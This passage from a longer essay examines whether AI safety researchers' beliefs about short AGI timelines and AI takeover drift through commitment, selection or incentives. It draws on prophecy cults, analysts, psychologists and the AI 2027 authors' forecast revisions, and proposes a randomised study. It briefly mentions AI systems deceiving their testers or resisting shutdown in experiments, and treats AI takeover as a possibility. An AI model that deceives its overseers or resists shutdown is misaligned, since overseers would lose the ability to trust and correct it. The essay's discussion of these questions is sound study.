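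Scholars of religion nevertheless came to think that prophetic groups usually survive. In a second paper, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly argues that survivorship bias misled them, because a group that still exists is easier to study than one that has vanished. The standard examples of survival are also weak. Of five groups in an influential 1985 review, two had fallen apart at once, a third had lost many of its members, and nobody can establish what happened to a fourth.

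Some movements outlive a failed prophecy by generations, but their survival doesn't show that their members resisted the evidence. Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues note in *The Economics of Faith* (2012) that the Seventh-day Adventists, who now number more than 16 million, grew out of the Millerites, who expected Judgment Day in the 1840s.

Suppose a group has 10 members with a credence of 90% and 20 with a credence of 50%, for an average of 63%. A date passes without the predicted event, and everyone reasonably divides their odds by three. The first 10 fall to 75% and the other 20 to 25%. If those 20 then leave, the group's average has risen from 63% to 75%, although every person has become less confident. The same could happen among AI researchers after a missed deadline, and a survey of those still in the field would make it look as if the failure had strengthened their belief.

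Most evidence about doomsday groups is what members said, perhaps partly to please one another. Augenblick and colleagues measured belief with money instead. Harold Camping, president of the American Christian radio network Family Radio, had announced that the world would begin to end on 21 May 2011. In the weeks before that date, the researchers offered his followers a choice between 5 dollars immediately and a larger sum, up to 500 dollars, four weeks later. Nearly all preferred the 5 dollars to any later amount. Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect the return of Christ but accept no date for it, asked only for the premium people usually want for waiting.

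For someone who cares only about the money and doesn't mind waiting, turning down 500 dollars later for 5 dollars now makes sense only if they are more than 99% sure of the prediction. So these followers meant what they said, and social pressure alone can't explain their choice, because they made it in private. The experiment did not measure how their beliefs changed after 21 May, including how quickly they gave up the prediction.

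Camping's own history is less encouraging. In a 1992 book, he proposed September 1994 as a possible date for the same events but did not claim to be certain. His organisation later said the book was incomplete because important biblical information was not yet known. After the 1994 prediction failed, he announced another date and said there was no longer any question about it.

These groups' evidence differed in quality from that of AI researchers, but the groups are useful as an extreme case of conditions that discourage people from correcting a belief. Their members had given up jobs and savings and spent their time among fellow believers, yet most of those whom researchers followed gave up the failed prediction or lost enthusiasm. AI researchers have staked less and are used to criticism, so it would be surprising if they clung harder to a date that had passed. However, they are probably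 better than most people at finding a plausible reason why the date was only slightly wrong.

### Analysts and psychologists

Two studies of professionals give a better idea of how strongly evidence might correct the shifts. In *Do Sell-Side Stock Analysts Exhibit Escalation of Commitment?*, John Beshears and Katherine Milkman (2011) studied analysts who publish company profit forecasts for investors. They compared those whose forecast for a quarter had been close to the consensus with those who had departed from it and been wrong.

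Suppose most analysts expected a company to earn 1 dollar per share in a quarter, and one expected 1.30 dollars. The company then reports 90 cents, which gives them all a reason to lower their full-year forecasts. Beshears and Milkman found that analysts with extreme forecasts moved less in the direction of the news than those who had stayed near the consensus. Private information might have justified this, but then their later forecasts should have been at least as accurate, and on average updating this way made them less accurate. Beshears and Milkman also found no sign that analysts gain financially by standing by an extreme forecast.

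Analysts were not randomly assigned to take unusual positions, so part of the difference may reflect character. Stubborn people may be more likely both to disagree with their colleagues and to ignore new information. The study also measured published forecasts, which an analyst might keep high to avoid embarrassment while privately expecting less. Even so, taking a conspicuous position seems to have slowed correction among paid experts who receive a clear numerical result every three months, though it did not stop it.

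Psychologists did somewhat better. Alex McDiarmid and colleagues (2021), in *Psychologists Update Their Beliefs about Effect Sizes after Replication Studies*, asked research psychologists how strongly they believed in published effects before and after four large projects tried to repeat the original experiments. The psychologists changed their minds in the direction of the results, by about as much as they had said they would, but by less than a Bayesian who trusted the replications would have.

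McDiarmid and colleagues found no evidence that psychologists with a stake in an effect revised their beliefs less, or that people became more critical of a replication when its result was unwelcome. Their study is the closest thing to a direct test of whether commitment makes researchers correct their beliefs less, and its result is reassuring. It does not rule out a small effect, and people who agree to have their beliefs tracked may be more willing than most to change them. People with a long record in a field can still find reasons to discount a result, as when critics of the 39-laboratory replication of the dissonance experiment questioned whether it had created the right conditions.

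The analysts and the psychologists may have differed because each analyst had publicly put their name to a forecast that stood out from everyone else's, while the psychologists were giving estimates in a survey, mostly about other people's findings. If a conspicuous public forecast slows correction, researchers known for predicting a particular date are at more risk than colleagues who do the same work quietly. Nobody has tested this directly.

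Both groups also had evidence that arrived soon, such as a profit report or a replication, and people largely agreed on what it measured. Researchers on AI scenarios often lack evidence of this kind.

### Feedback from dated milestones

Short timelines can provide feedback of this kind if researchers say in advance what they expect. Suppose an AI system has an 80% chance of reaching some agreed milestone by the end of next year if timelines are short, and a 30% chance if they are longer. Failure to reach it by then is 3.5 times as likely under longer timelines (70% versus 20%), so if no system does, everyone's odds on short timelines should fall by a factor of 3.5.

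Consider a researcher whose credence is a warranted 15%, and another who has drifted from 15% to 32% over five years without correction.

| Credence in short timelines | Before | After one missed milestone | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher without drift | 15% | 4.8% | 1.4% |
| Researcher with drift | 32% | 12% | 3.8% |

The gap between the two researchers' probabilities shrinks from 17 percentage points to about 2, so the drift is now almost harmless in practice. But the second researcher's odds are still 2.7 times as high as the first's. Ordinary updating preserves the earlier error because the same news moves both researchers' log-odds by the same amount.

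To remove the error itself (k in the model), the second researcher has to recognise that the starting point was too high. A record of past forecasts can show this. Someone who gave each of ten milestones a 70% chance of being reached on time, and saw only four reached, has good reason to distrust their estimates that can't be checked yet. Early milestones are therefore useful even when they provide little evidence about AGI, because they show how far to trust the forecaster.

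Benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do, suit this purpose well because a researcher can forecast the best score six months ahead and then check the forecast. It is less clear how the result bears on the scenario. If a given score has a 60% chance under short timelines and a 45% chance otherwise, reaching it multiplies the odds of short timelines by only 1.33. A researcher who treats every high score as a major step towards AGI will overreact, possibly in the direction that suits their work.

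People who can move a milestone don't correct their beliefs when it is missed. "AGI by the end of 2027" can be checked on a known date, but the deadline for "AGI within three years" moves back a day every day that someone holds that view. If a researcher holds it for ten years and AGI still hasn't arrived, they will have been wrong for at least the first seven without ever reaching a deadline. Forecasters who never stated what would count as AGI can also change the definition, deciding later that AGI has arrived or that the systems that fell short were never the kind they meant.

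If milestones arrive on time, both researchers should become more confident, but only the second is likely to conclude that they were right all along. If AI progress is fast, people who drifted towards short timelines will have a better record than colleagues who reasoned carefully and stayed at 15%, so they will have no reason to look for the error in their reasoning and will repeat it in their next estimates.

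### The scenario that gives no early answer

Takeover is harder to learn about, because a year in which it doesn't happen is weak evidence that it won't. Suppose a researcher estimates a 20% chance of a takeover within the next 20 years, equally likely to come in any of those years. After one year without a takeover, the estimate should fall from 20% to 19.2%, a drop of 0.05 in log-odds. If commitment added 0.2 a year, as in the model, it would raise the estimate four times as much as the year without a takeover lowered it.

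A year without an AI takeover is often little or no evidence against a later one. If AI systems could take over only after becoming much more capable than they are now, they would not have done so this year whether or not they eventually will, so the credence should not change. The first strong evidence might be the takeover itself, when a corrected estimate would be of little use.

Researchers can look for earlier signs, such as AI systems deceiving their testers or resisting shutdown in experiments. Such results can be real evidence, but people have to judge how far behaviour in a test predicts behaviour outside it. One person may see deception as an early sign of a takeover attempt, while another thinks the artificial set-up encouraged it. These judgements are very open to bias, as the forensic experts' were.

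Researchers can leave themselves less room to explain away evidence by writing down, before an experiment, which result would lower their estimate of the chance of an AI takeover, and by how much. If they can't name one, no result will correct them. Someone who thinks takeover is very unlikely should likewise write down what would raise their estimate, since a career spent building AI could make them reluctant to doubt its safety, and many years without incident would seem to confirm their view.

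People who work on both scenarios could also mistake feedback on one for feedback on the other. A researcher who correctly predicts AGI by a certain year deserves some trust as a forecaster of AI progress, but that success shows little about whether the resulting systems will pursue goals of their own. The researcher may still feel vindicated about both scenarios, and the public may agree, just when estimates of takeover matter most.

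## What is known about AI researchers and forecasters

No published survey or panel appears to have asked people for their timelines or risk estimates before they entered AI safety and again afterwards. Such a comparison would be the most direct evidence of belief drift. The available evidence consists of surveys that compare different groups, a few small before-and-after studies of other people, forecasters' published revisions, and insiders' accounts of their own thinking.

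### The same people asked twice

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports the answers of 49 AI researchers who predicted the arrival of human-level machine intelligence in 2016 and again in 2019. Their predicted date moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that could easily be due to chance. A study of 49 people can reliably detect an average shift only if it is at least about 0.4 standard deviations. The researchers were working on AI throughout, so the comparison doesn't show how forecasts change when someone takes a job in AI safety.

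The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the same experts repeatedly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that this may help separate real changes of mind from noise. The panel could also provide evidence on drift if enough members changed jobs while it was running and someone recorded their new jobs.

People's estimates of AI risk can rise without a change of job. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared the answers that 89 people gave before and after an event at Harvard. Their average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The same change in odds would raise a researcher's estimate from 15% to about 19%. If these people had started work at a safety organisation that week, someone surveying them could have attributed the rise to their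 new jobs. Studies of new researchers therefore need a comparison group of people who hear the same arguments but don't take such jobs.

People who already know the subject may be harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), people with training or work experience in machine learning rated their agreement with statements about AI before and after a short reading. None of the readings changed their views significantly.

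Organisers of some AI safety courses and hackathons have surveyed participants at the start and the end. In one survey, fellows who had been less aware of existential risks became much more aware of them. But being aware of a risk is different from thinking it likely, and a course provides new arguments and colleagues as well as new work.

### Differences between groups

Leaders in AI safety expect AGI much sooner than most AI researchers do. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who answered in February 2026, before a meeting on existential security. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033 and a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A much larger group of AI researchers, surveyed in 2023, gave a median date of 2047 for human-level AI, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

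Either belief drift or selection could produce such a gap. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, selection more than doubled the field's average credence. A commenter on the leaders' survey pointed out that people who think AGI is very far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders. Those who worry mainly about the harms of present-day AI often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend such a meeting.

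Learning could also explain part of the gap. The leaders answered more than two years after the AI researchers, so they had seen more progress. Among AI researchers in general, the median forecast moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in the 2023 survey, as the technology improved. Most of them had not built their careers around short timelines, so a similar shift among safety researchers would not by itself indicate drift.

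Comparing newcomers with people who have worked in AI safety for ten years would not show whether the work itself strengthens belief. Doubters leave the field, and people who joined when it was obscure probably needed a stronger belief in it than those who join now.

In the 2025 survey of experts, people who thought AGI should never be built held very different technical beliefs from those who wanted to build it as fast as possible. Their beliefs may have shaped their preferences, or the reverse, so the direction of cause is just as unclear here. Survey designers have long tried to include several camps. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed technical researchers as well as philosophers and theorists who were often critical of claims of easy progress. Including more camps makes a survey more representative, but it cannot show how anyone came to hold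 their view.

### Forecasts within a lifetime

People have long suspected AI forecasters of wishful thinking. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested whether forecasters tend to predict that AI will arrive just in time for them to see it, by comparing 95 dated predictions with each forecaster's life expectancy. The predictions did not cluster around the end of the forecasters' lives. More than a third put AI 15 to 25 years away.

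This counts against one motive, the hope of living to see AI. It is weak evidence about drift, because Armstrong and Sotala compared different people and did not examine what they had staked on their forecasts. The date a forecaster would find convenient has also changed. Someone who hopes AI will cure ageing would want it soon, but someone who expects a takeover would prefer it to come after their death.

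### The authors of AI 2027

In April 2025, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI surpasses humans within about three years. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland have been publishing their estimates for years. Their record is the closest available equivalent to a before-and-after study of people who publicly committed to a scenario, although it covers only two people, who were not randomly selected.

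In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening. By the time of publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, both later than the year in the title. The authors still considered 2027 the most likely single year, but they never claimed to be confident of it.

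AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the medians up to January 2026. Later figures come from the group's updates, which focus on an earlier milestone, the automated coder. This is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Date of estimate | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
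|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft begun | AGI | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

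While the two men were writing the scenario, Lifland's median moved seven years closer to 2027, but Kokotajlo's moved a year later. If writing a scenario simply made people believe it, both medians should have moved towards 2027. The gap between them shrank from 11 years to three, as one would expect if the men were influencing each other. Kokotajlo said he had lengthened his timelines mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing. Lifland gave several reasons for shortening his, including better test results than he had expected and early versions of the group's forecasting model. He wrote that he had forgotten the reason for his mid-2024 revision, but that it was at least partly "due to spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines".

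Over the nine months after publication, both authors moved their medians later, Kokotajlo by almost three years and Lifland by about four. Lifland cited corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. Kokotajlo said events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. He changed his estimate even though the scenario's title was famous and he had acted on short timelines in his private life. In February 2024 he wrote that he expected to need his money within about three years, because he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving in that time.

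Their medians moved earlier again in April 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the main reasons, most of which concern the time horizon, a measure used by the research organisation METR. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The forecasters had estimated that the horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. After new METR results, Kokotajlo revised this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him.

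The new doubling time rests on measurements that anyone can check, while the lower requirement depends more on Kokotajlo's judgement. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at 4 months each. On a simple extrapolation, then, about a third of his revision came from lowering the requirement. He may have been right to lower it, but a bias could more easily affect this judgement than the measured trend.

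*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two ways of predicting when an automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other extrapolates uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version of the uplift method, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

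The result depends heavily on the inputs. Kokotajlo considered 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible value for current uplift. With that value, uplift minus 1 would have to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes 8.9 doublings and puts the automated coder in spring 2030. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its three authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when choosing such values. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's output before setting his own values. Kokotajlo became more confident because all three methods gave him similar dates. That agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method.

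### Movement and level

These revisions are evidence against a fixed belief, but they do not show that the revised estimates are unbiased, since a person can update normally and still carry an earlier error forward. For example, if the evidence warrants a median of 2030, then 2032, then 2030 again, someone whose estimates are always two years too early will give 2028, then 2030, then 2028.

The evidence leaves much to forecasters' judgment. Kokotajlo and Lifland work together and see largely the same data, yet in August their medians for the automated coder were more than two years apart. In a comment for the AI Futures Project, Lifland guessed that the biggest difference outside their model's explicit settings was a "pure vibes-level difference". Kokotajlo felt that progress in coding agents pointed to 2027 or perhaps 2028, and Lifland felt that the automated coder would take longer. At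 least one of these intuitions must be wrong, but neither man can tell which from the disagreement alone.

Their medians also don't show how unsure they are. Lifland gave an 80% chance that the automated coder would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070. What they are forecasting has changed too. Until August, some of the authors had tried to allow for deliberate slowdowns and others had not, but the August figures are based on AI developing as fast as is technically possible. Removing an allowance for slowdowns makes a forecast earlier even if the forecaster has learned nothing new.

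A larger revision followed in November 2026. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that its AI progress was about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Every author now thought that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development.

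A surprise this large is a reason to revise a forecast, so the change looks much more like learning than drift. How far to revise depends on how much one trusts the report. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence and said it was proprietary. People who have publicly predicted fast progress may find it easier to trust such a report than people who have publicly doubted that progress would be fast. Testing this would require knowing how the same forecasters would have treated an equally redacted report of a slowdown.

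Zvi wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people should have made the revisions months earlier, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. He also worried that others were overreacting, and put the chance of AI replacing human AI researchers in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If he is right about the delay, the dates in the authors' August forecasts were too late, whereas attachment to *AI 2027* would have made them too early.

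### What insiders say about themselves

Several people in or near the field have described motives for believing in an AI scenario. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk* is by a would-be AI safety researcher who already had skills that promised money and respect, and who felt that the only thing left to want was cosmic significance. A real threat of extinction would have supplied that significance. The motive existed before any career in AI safety, so the account is closer to selection (people with the motive are drawn to the field) than to drift (working in the field changes their beliefs).

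*Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, by a former bias researcher, suggests that motives could bias beliefs about AI risk in either direction. Some people look forward to a bright future, while others take pride in being willing to face disaster. The researcher also reports a personal bias, having put off writing the article for fear of doing it badly and turning readers against the subject.

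Jessica Taylor, who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019) that short timelines bring money and attention to organisations that work on AI, which gives the people in them a reason to exaggerate. This incentive could change what organisations say publicly without changing anyone's private beliefs, if people with short timelines speak up and others keep quiet.

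Yudkowsky described something closer to belief drift in 2022, when he complained about people who adopt a doubtful assumption because they see no hope without it. In his view, they rarely stop at one assumption, and soon they are planning for a world that is little like the real one. Three independent assumptions with a 30% chance each will all hold less than 3% of the time. Researchers can still use the leverage argument if they remember these odds, but if they forget them, they will act as if the 3% were close to certain. Yudkowsky was describing what he had seen in others and did not measure how often it happened.

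Others in the field reply that the pressure towards long timelines is stronger. People don't want to sound like cranks, and predicting that nothing dramatic will happen makes them look sensible. One forecaster admitted that wanting children made it hard to accept a high risk from AI. The same forecaster disliked the embarrassment of being proved wrong, and noted that nobody would live to get credit for a correct prediction of doom. These motives discourage belief in short timelines or high risk, and commitment to AI safety work might partly offset them. In that case, the work could make a researcher's credence both higher and more accurate.

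All of this evidence is testimony, and people are poor judges of what caused their beliefs. Lifland's remark about spending time with people who had shorter timelines is more useful than most, because he linked it to a dated revision of his own timeline from 2038 to 2035. But he also said he had forgotten his reasons, and he may have encountered good arguments as well as confident colleagues.

### Who gains from the belief

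Critics on each side accuse the other of believing what is in its financial interest. Marcus argued in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that scenarios like AI 2027 are practically marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which can raise more money if investors believe AGI is close. By his account, safety researchers who warn that AGI is imminent are helping the companies they worry about.

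Most AI safety organisations depend on donors who are concerned about advanced AI, according to Transformer. One of these donors, Coefficient Giving, has committed more than 205 million dollars to AI safety since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder. Transformer quotes a concern raised in one paper that researchers worried about AI are "naturally prone to over-interpret" signs of AI systems going rogue. On the company side, a former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar for publication than claims about its downsides.

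An online argument about Mechanize, a start-up that aims to speed up AI, shows how hard such accusations are to settle. A critic suggested that its founders doubted the danger of AI because they stood to get rich from it. Someone replied that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that donors might leave if the two decided extinction was unlikely. Others answered that both could earn as much elsewhere, while a successful founder could become a billionaire.

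Both sides then pointed to the order of events. One of the founders said he had argued against AI risk since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start the company. Yudkowsky said he had once received a gift of cryptocurrency, partly so that he could afford to change his mind, and that he had already sharply changed his institute's mission twice. Money can't have created a belief that came before it, but it could still make someone slower to give that belief up.

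Short timelines and AI takeover also create different incentives. Companies and safety organisations can both gain from short timelines, since investors and donors give more when AGI seems close. Their incentives differ more on takeover, because a safety organisation's case for funding gets stronger as takeover seems more likely, while a company wants to appear able to prevent it. If money were the main influence on their beliefs, the two groups should agree more about timelines than about takeover.

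AI researchers and forecasters do not always agree about timelines. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a safety researcher examined Anthropic's forecast and expected it to be clearly wrong by the middle of 2027. This disagreement is hard to explain if safety researchers simply adopt whatever timeline makes their work seem most urgent.

### A study that could detect drift

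Random assignment could separate drift from selection, and AI safety training programmes are well placed to provide it because they have many more qualified applicants than places. MATS is almost as hard to get into as Harvard, according to Transformer, and another programme received more than 650 applications for about 24 places. Some applicants would be equally happy with either of two projects, and a programme could assign them to one by lot.

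One project could be useful mainly if AGI arrives within three years, and the other mainly if it takes at least fifteen. Within each project, the programme could also randomly assign some people to write papers arguing for the project's scenario and others to build tools for it. If self-persuasion is the main cause of drift, credences should shift mostly among the writers. If commitment to the project is enough to cause drift, the builders' credences should shift too. A third group, in the same offices, would work on something equally useful in both scenarios. Changes in their credences would show how much news and office conversation had shifted everyone's.

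An outside team would collect the credences, so that applicants had no reason to give the answers they thought the programme wanted. The first measurement should come before people apply, and it would help to take it twice, to see how much people's answers vary before they have started any work. A forecaster who commented on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* placed some of his views closer to Kokotajlo's, then thought more carefully and found that he was close to Lifland on two of the main milestones, and he remarked that his views were not very stable.

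The team would use fixed dates and definitions and, as in Leila's case, ask separately about the scenario, the success of the work and its leverage. It could add questions that can be answered within months, such as what the best score on a benchmark will be. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks. If people on the short-timelines project started to overestimate such scores, the team could identify the error without waiting for AGI.

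To separate drift from learning, everyone would receive the same monthly summary of new evidence. Participants would still learn other things from their own projects, so at the end of the year they would all read the evidence from both projects, compiled by someone who worked on neither, and then answer again. If the groups had differed only because they had seen different evidence, most of the gap should close. Any remaining gap would be a reasonable estimate of drift.

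The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose each project pushes its members' log-odds by 0.2 towards its own scenario, as in the earlier model, and individual changes over the year have a standard deviation of 0.8. The study would then need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one project and the neutral group. The difference between the two opposed projects would be twice as large, so about 63 people in each would be enough. Detecting a difference between the writers and the builders would take more people.

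A programme that can't assign projects at random could follow applicants who narrowly won or missed a place. The two groups would be similar at the start, and the study would need no change to admissions. But those who got in would gain new colleagues, training and information along with a project, so a difference in belief a year later would show the effect of entering the field, not just of working on a project.
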